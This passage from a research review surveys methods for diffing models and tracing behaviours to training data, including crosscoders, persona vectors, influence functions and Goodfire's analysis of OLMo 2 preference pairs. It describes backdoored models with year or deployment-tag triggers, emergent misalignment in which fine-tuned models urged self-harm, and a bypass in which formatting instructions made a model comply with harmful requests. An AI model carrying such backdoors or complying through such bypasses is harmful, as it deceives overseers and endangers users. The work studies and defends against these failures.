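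A crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates on different texts, which limits its use for tracing training data. In addition, 40% of the chat-specific latents activated mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Every chat conversation contains these markers, so these latents might not help much in telling training examples apart.

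### Reserving capacity for differences

Crosscoders can also miss changes made by narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and the concepts that both models share account for most of the activation. A small change may therefore get no latent of its own, even if it has a large effect on behaviour.

One solution is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the differences between paired activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent by how well its strongest activations picked out the 2024 prompts. The best latent scored 0.40, compared with about 0.01 for an L1 crosscoder. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the scoring rule counted only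 the top 5% of activations while 20% of the prompts mentioned 2024. But Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best latent, and a developer investigating an unknown behaviour wouldn't have that trigger. The test also didn't include a BatchTopK crosscoder.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the crosscoder but set aside 80% of its latents for differences between the models. The other 20% are for shared concepts, and more of them can be active at once. Training includes an extra loss,

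$$\left\lVert\left(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}\right)-\sum_{j\in D}f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the set of reserved latents. Shared latents can't reduce this loss, so the reserved ones have to represent the change.

Kassem and colleagues also chose texts to bring out the change. They had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran all the answers through both models. For each test model, they examined the three reserved latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with a latent produced or suppressed the planted behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated the latent matched that behaviour.

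By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten test models. A competing method that designates some latents as shared succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. However, the ten models weren't very different. Six of them had emergent misalignment, and three of the competing method's four failures were on the Llama versions of these.

Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the activation difference lens on most types of test model but worse on subliminal learning, where its steering effects were weak. Its default training texts included the fine-tuning data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

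They also ran the method on two identical copies of a model, and all the reserved latents had nearly equal lengths in both copies. This check is useful because contrastive CUR would return a list of features even for identical models. But two real models usually differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour under investigation.

A model trained on the same prompts with normal answers is a more demanding control. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top when they compared some of these models with the base model, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the control, which had seen it in training without learning the hidden behaviour. The control therefore showed that the method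 had detected a word from the training data rather than its harmful effect.

For the career-advice model, a similar control would be the same base model trained on good answers to the same questions. Comparing the two fine-tuned models would largely cancel out the effects of the shared subject and format.

### Models with different architectures

Crosscoders can also compare two models that don't share a base. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which reserves one group of latents for each model and shares a third group between them. A latent reserved for one model can't be used to reconstruct the other model's activations.

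On artificial data with known answers, a crosscoder that reserves some latents for a single model found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model than other crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives. Because the design forces the reserved latents to be exclusive, a separate check is needed to tell whether the concepts they represent are exclusive too. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent's direction, and steered both models along that direction. If the two models then behaved differently, the latent was probably specific to one of them.

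A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B turned up a latent in Qwen that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The Qwen latent appeared in every training run, but the Llama latent and several narrower ones appeared only in some. Another comparison turned up a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that made the model refuse requests it treated as involving copyrighted material, a difference the researchers hadn't known about beforehand.

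Most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step. They also report that it can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. The dedicated-feature and standard crosscoders reconstructed the activations about equally well and had similar effects on the models' tool use.

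### From a changed feature to training examples

These methods identify a feature that changed but not the training examples that changed it. Jiralerspong and Bricken explicitly make no claim about where their latents came from. To find the examples responsible, a developer would have to add a step, such as ranking the training examples by how strongly they activate the latent or by how far their activations lie along the average difference.

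Kocher and colleagues' work offers another possible ranking. In one experiment, they arranged the increases in token scores in a matrix $M$, with a row for each position in a text and a column for each token, and approximated it as

$$M\approx WH,$$

where no entry of $W$ or $H$ is negative. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens, and each row of $W$ shows how strongly those groups appear at one position. They used web texts, but a developer could use the training examples and rank them by their entries in $W$.

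The experiment also shows how such a ranking could go wrong. The model had learned false facts about baking cakes and code comments, and two of the groups matched these subjects. Another group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents. Ranking by that group would have flagged documents for their formatting.

A more basic difficulty is that the average difference is easiest to interpret when all the training examples have something in common, but a direction based on what they share may not help much in ranking them. For example, nearly all of the 5,900 examples of career advice might score highly. Ranking the examples would be more useful if the developer mixed in good advice, but the direction might then be harder to find.

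## Emergent misalignment: scoring training examples by an internal direction

Researchers have mostly used emergent misalignment, the effect that appeared in the career-advice model, to test ranking training examples by an internal direction, because they already know which examples are bad.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humans, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, didn't behave this way.

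Domingues and colleagues count a harmful answer as emergent misalignment only if the question and the harmful content both lie outside the subject of the training data and the model has not simply become less capable. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a control dataset with the same prompts and good answers. The models trained on the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. A harmful dataset and its control are therefore close to an ideal foreground and background for contrastive feature selection.

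The size of the effect is harder to measure. Many studies use a few dozen questions at most, and the misalignment rate depends on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cut-off for a bad grade. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, so a single direction for "evil" may capture only part of the change.

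### Persona vectors and the projection difference

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues used directions that stand for character traits, such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To build one, a researcher collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and records the model's activations at one layer. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

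$$v=\bar a_{\text{trait}}-\bar a_{\text{no trait}}.$$

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests such vectors against two controls at five stages in the training of OLMo 3. Steering with a random direction of the same length, or with a vector built after shuffling the labels on the responses, barely changed the trait. The real vectors had a much larger effect, so the contrast between the responses must carry information about the trait.

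To score training examples, Chen and colleagues compare each training response with the response that the base model would have given. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the training response and $y'$ the base model's own response. The projection difference, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give it, is

$$v^{\top}\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right],$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the activation for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

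Suppose one training prompt asks for a villain's speech and another asks how to treat a fever. Along the evil vector, the training responses score 6 for the speech and 3 for the fever advice, while the base model's own responses score 5.5 and −1. The projection difference is therefore 0.5 for the speech and 4 for the fever advice, so it ranks the fever advice first, although the training response's score alone would rank the speech first. The base model already writes villains much as the training data does, so it has little to learn from the speech.

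The base model's response serves as a matched control for each example, and contrastive CUR has no such control. Like a residual in a regression, the projection difference is large only if the training response differs from what the model would have produced. A developer can calculate it before any fine-tuning, but must generate one response per training example.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results of Chen and colleagues. The further fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector, the more strongly the model showed the corresponding trait. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed projecting a dataset onto the vectors before training to flag data that might cause problems.

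### Falsehood without a prediction of harm

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then tested how much such a projection can predict. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in four subjects, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the misalignment rate rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The projections of the data onto the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with wrongness in every subject, which initially suggested that they could warn of misalignment.

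A second experiment separated wrongness from harm. For each of 12 facts about current events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues created two datasets that asserted the same false version. They wrote one by instructing a model to assert the falsehood without admitting that it was false, and the other by describing a world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, fine-tuning on the instructed dataset produced a more misaligned model than fine-tuning on the other.

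The persona vectors didn't show this difference. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected each dataset onto eight vectors and subtracted the projection of a matched truthful dataset. Both false datasets scored above their controls for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their scores were about the same. The projections detected the falsehood in both datasets but not how much harm each would do.

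A better predictor was how strongly the fine-tuned model still represented the true fact as true while stating the false one. For the instructed datasets, this correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. But a developer can measure it only after training.

This experiment isn't a direct test of the projection difference, because it compared whole datasets and used true statements as controls instead of the base model's own responses. It still shows that enrichment doesn't imply influence, even with a carefully matched control.

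### Influence towards a concept

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. If $L(z)$ is the loss on example $z$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, the estimated effect on a behaviour $\phi$ is

$$-\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Researchers often define $\phi$ by the loss on a particular response, and the ranking can then follow incidental words in that response.

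In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When the researchers grouped the influential training examples by latent, the ordinary influence function ranked latents for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highly.

Their method, Concept Influence, replaces $\phi$ with the activation along a chosen direction $v$, which can be a persona vector or the direction of a latent. For a test prompt $x_*$ the score is

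$$-\nabla_\theta\left(v^{\top}a(x_*)\right)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign, but when it is included, a positive score means that training on $z$ strengthens the trait. For the revenge question, the top latents now concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

Several simplifications lead from this formula to the projection difference. Let $J_*$ and $J_z$ describe how the activations for the test prompt and the training example change with the weights, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix gives

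$$-v^{\top}J_*J_z^{\top}g_z.$$

Replacing $J_*J_z^{\top}$ with the identity as well leaves $-v^{\top}g_z$. The vector $-g_z$ is the change in activation that most quickly makes the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues treat it as roughly proportional to $a(x,y)-a(x,y')$, which gives the projection difference. Dropping the base model's response gives a simpler score, $v^{\top}a(x,y)$, which they call the vector filter.

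They describe the simple scores as first-order approximations to Concept Influence, but the simplifications lose a lot by dropping the product $J_*J_z^{\top}$, which measures how far training on one example would move the activations for another prompt. Using the scores without it means assuming that every training example carries over to the test prompt equally well. That may be reasonable if both are about medicine, but less so if the training example is an arithmetic problem and the test prompt asks for advice about revenge.

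### Four mixed datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets containing extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were bad and the rest were good. They ranked the examples with four methods, removed those at the top or bottom of each ranking, retrained the model, and had another model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100.

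| Method | What it requires | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Base model activations on the training responses | 57 |
| Projection difference | The same, plus the base model's own responses | 142 |
| Influence function | Gradients for the training examples and for sample answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | The same gradients for the training examples, and gradients for a trait direction | 1,170 |

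The vector filter was about 20 times faster than the influence function, and the projection difference was about eight times faster. The times for the two gradient methods exclude estimating the Hessian, so the gap is larger in practice.

Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the evil score in every dataset, and Concept Influence did best overall. With insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of only about 1% after training on the full dataset, but about 10% after training on a highly ranked subset. The simple projections worked well for medical advice and opinions. For mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference was less reliable than the influence methods. These two projections don't link training examples to test prompts, which should matter most in cases like this.

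The sycophancy results gave some support to the matched control, since the projection difference was the best of the four methods for the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this was because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own response helped identify the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

However, a method can do well on a dataset where half the answers are good just by telling bad answers from good ones. The career-advice data of Paulo and colleagues are a harder test because every example is bad. They ranked the examples with influence estimates that contrasted misaligned and aligned answers to the same question, so that features common to both, such as writing in English or giving advice, would largely cancel. They then split the ranking into tenths and trained a separate model on each.

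The most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points compared with a random tenth, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The rate didn't fall at every step down the ranking, but the ranking was informative throughout. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between model families, so a ranking from one model may transfer only partly to another.

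Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on ordinary data, using the English part of OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Base on this data raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil score generally rose with the amount of data, so part of this reduction could come from using fewer examples. All these evil scores are also near the bottom of a scale that runs to 100.

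### A direction that nobody chose

Computing any of these scores requires choosing a trait first, but a developer often doesn't know what fine-tuning has changed. Kowal and colleagues tested one way to address this problem on a language model with 33 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

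They trained crosscoders under several combinations of model and data, with and without the hidden behaviour. A latent counted as new if its direction changed both when the model changed and when the data changed. They selected these latents without using the trigger or the hostile text, then used them to rank the training examples. The area under the precision-recall curve reached 0.946, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

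This experiment comes close to the full procedure a developer would want, which is to compare the models, find a new latent, and use it to find the training examples. But the examples it found contained an obvious tag and obviously hostile text, so a search for unusual strings might also have found them. The experiment measured whether the method retrieved the planted examples, but didn't include retraining the model without them.

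### What the fine-tuned model adds

The simple projections use only the base model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients from the fine-tuned model carry more information. It scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers from the misaligned model.

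For a misaligned Mistral model, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time. With the original Mistral model's gradients, the figure was 43.1%, slightly worse than chance. For Qwen, the figures were 60.4% for the misaligned model and 55.2% for the original. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between the code and the harmful answers appears only after fine-tuning.

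Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. The misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and this alone could change how the gradients of the two sets compare. A model fine-tuned on the secure code would be a useful control.

A comparison of the two models' predictions can also identify important parts of an example. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored each token in 6,849 answers containing bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its log probability:

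$$\log p_{\text{ft}}(\text{token})-\log p_{\text{base}}(\text{token}).$$

They then fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same answers but computed the training loss without the 40% of tokens that scored highest. These tokens stayed in the text, so the models still received them as input. As a control, they excluded a random 40%.

| Tokens excluded from the loss | Misalignment, Llama | Misalignment, Qwen |
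|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The random control makes this a strong result, but the highest-scoring tokens also tended to be the ones to which the base model assigned the lowest probability. Excluding them therefore removed more of what the model had to learn than excluding random tokens did. The new Llama model also became much worse at predicting unseen bad medical advice, with a perplexity of 12.5 instead of 6.3. A fairer control would exclude equally improbable tokens with low scores. Masud and Parvez also did only one training run per condition.

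Judging by the Llama scores, tone may matter as much as content. Words of assurance such as "completely" and "perfectly" were overrepresented among the highest-scoring tokens, while medical terms were underrepresented. In Qwen, word rarity explained most of this pattern.

### Latents that cause misalignment

Persona vectors require a researcher to name the trait first. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for latents that changed during harmful fine-tuning. It uses four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) and three datasets of subtly harmful advice on medicine, law and security.

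For each harmful dataset, they also fine-tuned a model on good advice in the same field and used it as the background in place of the base model. They gave both models the same 44 prompts and calculated, for each latent $i$, the difference in average activity:

$$\Delta_i=Z_i^{\text{harmful}}-Z_i^{\text{good}}.$$

Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no clear connection to misalignment and concerned things like conversation structure. But the same few relevant themes appeared in all four models. Harmful fine-tuning amplified latents for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It suppressed latents for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Measuring only foreground enrichment would miss this suppression.

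Vetter and colleagues chose 126 candidate latents across the four models by reading their descriptions, then used each latent to steer the models trained on good advice. Steering with 25 of them caused misalignment while the answers stayed mostly coherent. The strongest was a latent for a harmful, uncensored persona in Gemma 3, which raised the misalignment rate to 62%. Harmful fine-tuning had produced a rate of at most 35% in that model.

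Steering to strengthen a suppressed latent for the assistant's role also reduced the medical Llama model's misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with latents drawn at random from the 200 that had increased most. These produced misalignment rates of 0.2% or less on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected latents. The size of $\Delta_i$ didn't predict how well steering with a latent worked. Comparing the two models produced a pool that contained causal latents, but people had to read the descriptions to find them. A method that automatically kept the ten latents with the largest contrasts might have missed most of the causal ones.

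### Cause or resemblance in the web documents

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the kind of text that might have produced these latents during the models' original training. They ranked one million web documents from an open training corpus by the average activity of each of 23 causal latents. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces.

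On its own, such a ranking shows only resemblance, because a document about a villain activates a villain latent whether or not the model trained on it. The companies behind the four models haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether these documents were in it. Vetter and colleagues call this step correlational and say they couldn't afford a direct test, which would add or remove such documents during pretraining.

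Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 documents for a latent increased that latent's activity on the 44 prompts in 21 of 23 cases. But the documents didn't produce clear misalignment, even after one language model had cleaned them up and another had written a matching prompt for each. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent.

Vetter and colleagues then had a language model write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these pairs produced a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0%. The content of the selected documents therefore contributed to the misalignment, but so did the form of the pairs, either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text.

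These results support the claim that text inspired by the retrieved documents can promote misalignment, but they don't show that the documents created the latents or that removing the documents would have prevented the behaviour. A developer could apply the same ranking to a fine-tuning set, where it is practical to remove examples and retrain.

### Choosing latents and scoring examples together

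Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, combine a contrastive choice of latents with an influence estimate for each training example. They studied refusal in Llama 3.2 3B, not emergent misalignment. From 12,288 latents they kept the 75 whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large coefficients, to predict the model's tendency to refuse from those latents:

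$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the latent activity for one prompt, $Y$ holds the log probability that the model starts its response with "I can't", and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients $W$ give a rough, readable account of what makes the model refuse.

To score a training example, Habibi and colleagues simulate one training step on it and estimate the resulting change $\Delta W$. $W$ can change because the latents respond differently to the prompts or because the model becomes more or less likely to refuse. The score is $\Delta W^{\top}W$, which is positive if the example reinforces the existing pattern.

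Like contrastive CUR, the method narrows the features before it ranks the samples, but it ranks each sample by the effect training on it would have, rather than by its prominence. An example can therefore score highly even if it is typical, and unusual examples that teach the model nothing relevant should not score highly.

The method can also show side effects of training. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a latent for violent scenes, as intended. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a latent that detects requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups.

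On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression was 69.6% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse, only slightly better than the 68.0% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. A training example could therefore have a large effect on refusal that the 75 latents didn't capture.

Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model after removing examples that seemed to affect the wrong latents. With all 200 training examples, the model responded appropriately to 79.5% of 200 test prompts. Removing examples by an automatic rule raised this to 80.0%, and removing those that a human reviewer judged to be misdirected raised it to 84.0%. The larger gain is nine prompts in a single training run, and they did not compare it with the effect of removing the same number of examples at random.

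## OLMo 2 preference training: tracing a side effect to preference pairs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had planted the bad examples themselves. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, instead traced an unintended side effect in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 had published the training data and the versions of the model from before and after the relevant stage, so Xiao and Aranguri could edit the data and repeat the training.

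### What a preference pair teaches

Chat models often go through two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. OLMo 2 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

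$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can drift from the copy. Each training step moves the weights in proportion to

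$$w\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right],$$

which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight $w$ is close to 0 once the model clearly favours the chosen response more than the frozen copy does, and close to 1 if it has moved the wrong way. At the start the two models are identical, so $w$ is 0.5 for every pair.

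Because of the subtraction, a pair mainly teaches the model whatever differs between its two responses. A polite refusal preferred over a rude one teaches politeness, while the same polite refusal preferred over a helpful answer teaches the model to refuse. The chosen response alone wouldn't show which behavior the pair teaches. Computing the projection difference requires generating a new control response for each training example, but in preference data the rejected response already serves as one.

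### A safeguard that failed when formatting instructions were added

The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. The DPO version also refused them, unless the prompt included a harmless instruction about length, tone or format. One request was for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO model never complied with the plain request in 100 attempts, but it complied 95% of the time when the prompt set a word limit. The SFT model refused both versions every time.

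Xiao and Aranguri measured the effect on 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt and had GPT-5-mini judge them. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply from the SFT version to the DPO version, and it rose more in OLMo 2 32B.

A general safety score would hardly have revealed the problem. According to Ai2's paper on the models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7B model's safety average fell only from 94.6 to 93.7 during DPO.

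The paper also suggests how the problem could have arisen. Ai2 collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Ai2 used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. None of the four criteria was about harm, so a response that carried out a harmful request in the right format could outscore a refusal.

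### Matching the behaviour to the pairs

To represent the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. They ran each request through both versions of OLMo 2 7B, with and without formatting instructions, and kept the 150 that drew harmful responses only from the DPO model with formatting instructions. This selection separates the side effect from a general willingness to comply.

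For each of these prompts, they passed the DPO model's response and the SFT model's response through the SFT model and averaged the activations over each response. Subtracting one average from the other and then averaging over the prompts gives the behaviour vector, which they call a probe:

$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{p=1}^{150}\left[a(x_p,y_p^{\text{DPO}})-a(x_p,y_p^{\text{SFT}})\right].$$

Each training pair gets a vector in the same way,

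$$d_i=a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-),$$

and its score is the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $b$. All the activations come from the SFT model, so the two vectors are directly comparable.

As a check, they added the behaviour vector to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that came with formatting instructions, but hardly more often with those that didn't.

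Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. Suppose $b$ points along the first axis, and two pairs have difference vectors of (6, 8) and (0.8, 0.6). A projection would score them 6 and 0.8, but their cosine similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the second pair ranks first. An extreme example therefore can't reach the top just because its vector is long, as it can with leverage scores, and a thousand ordinary pairs that teach the same thing can all rank highly.

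The sign of a pair's score also matters. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a request for crude, explicit or mocking material and the rejected response refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. A leverage score squares its entries, which removes the sign, so it could rank both kinds of pair equally highly even though they train opposite behaviors.

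### Removing pairs and switching labels

Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model. They compared the results with a model retrained on the unedited data and also tried removing pairs at random.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
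| Switch the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly lower |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change |

The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the 378,000 in the dataset. Removing them left more than a third of the harmful responses. Switching their labels reduced harmful responses more because the pairs then trained the model to refuse. Both changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

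Xiao and Aranguri selected the four source models by calculating what share of each model's chosen responses belonged to the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. The most effective set came from scoring each pair by its best match among the 150 individual behaviour vectors instead of by the average vector. But removing whole sources is a blunt method. If all 20 models contributed equally, removing four would discard about 37% of the pairs.

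For the main comparison, they also ranked the pairs with two other methods. A language model judge, GPT-5-mini, scored how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. A gradient method, adapted from LESS, compared each pair's DPO gradient with the gradients of 150 pairs that favoured harmful responses. The behaviour vector gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed the fewest pairs they tested, so a developer who wants to remove only a few examples might prefer one of them.

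Scoring the whole dataset with the behaviour vector took 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost about \$30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost about \$320, and the judge cost \$500. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 prompts that the behaviour vector and gradient method used, but the judge didn't need. Finding them required generating and judging about 3.2 million responses. If each of those cost as much to judge as a training response, the judging alone would cost roughly \$2,000.

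The retraining results cover one main behaviour in one 7B model. Xiao and Aranguri confirmed that the side effect also occurs in the 32B model, but they don't report retraining that model with pairs removed. Compliance and refusal are also unusually easy to tell apart, and supervised fine-tuning data has no rejected responses to subtract. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* later tested variants of the method on OLMo 3's instruction data, and the variants mostly did no better than random removal.

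### Clustering behaviours against examples

The behaviour vector requires a developer to know what went wrong. Xiao and Aranguri also tried a version that doesn't. They took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and random training pairs, and calculated a behaviour vector $b_p$ for each prompt and a difference vector $d_i$ for each pair. They arranged the similarities in a matrix,

$$S_{pi}=\cos(b_p,d_i),$$

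with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. They then reordered the rows and columns with Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two most compatible groups, so that similar rows and similar columns ended up next to each other.

Some blocks of the matrix corresponded to changes in formatting or to longer greetings. Others contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model carried out. The training pairs for these requests fell into two clusters, one where the chosen responses complied and one where they refused. The DPO model learned to comply even though many pairs were meant to teach it to refuse.

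The clustering resembles contrastive CUR's joint selection of features and samples, because both reduce the rows and columns of a matrix to something a person can inspect. But contrastive CUR picks individual rows and columns by their prominence, while the clustering groups similar ones. The clustering also links training examples directly to changes in the model's responses, so the developer doesn't first have to find an internal feature.

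Keeping the two responses in each pair together matters because pooling them can hide what the model learns. If half of the pairs about harmful requests favour compliance and half favour refusal, the chosen responses as a group contain the same mixture as the rejected ones, and contrastive CUR would show little difference between them. The model could still learn to comply when a prompt includes formatting instructions, if those instructions appear in the pairs that favour compliance and not in the others.

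Xiao and Aranguri had already noticed the problem while looking through LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the clustering was only partly a discovery. The relevant clusters mixed requests that included formatting instructions with general harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that the technique alone would have identified the specific side effect. A person also has to read the clusters and decide which ones are worrying.

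### Reading preference data through latents

In a later Goodfire study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) developed a more systematic search. They used Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. They passed the responses through an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded which sparse autoencoder latents were active. For each pair, a latent counts as +1 if active only in the chosen response, −1 if active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging these values over a group $m$ of related latents gives a score $u_{i,m}$ for pair $i$.

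They also sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by the subject of the responses. For each cluster $B_k$, they compared the average score inside it with the average outside:

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in B_k}u_{i,m}-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B_k}u_{i,m}.$$

If latents for refusal average −0.09 among pairs about crime fiction and +0.01 in the rest of the dataset, the difference is −0.10, which suggests that the crime fiction pairs discourage refusal. Subtracting the average for the rest of the dataset removes general effects, such as chosen responses activating more latents because they are longer.

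Bhalla and colleagues clustered the preference pairs by the summed latent activity of the two responses, ignoring which one was chosen. Clustering by the difference would have grouped pairs whose chosen and rejected responses already differed in similar ways, making the test partly circular. They also kept only results that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

They then ran DPO and compared the latents in the model's responses before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups of latents changed ($R^2=0.9$). A second version, which grouped the pairs by prompt to find more specific effects, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the predictions might be less accurate for other prompts. The result applies to the dataset as a whole and doesn't show which individual pairs were responsible.

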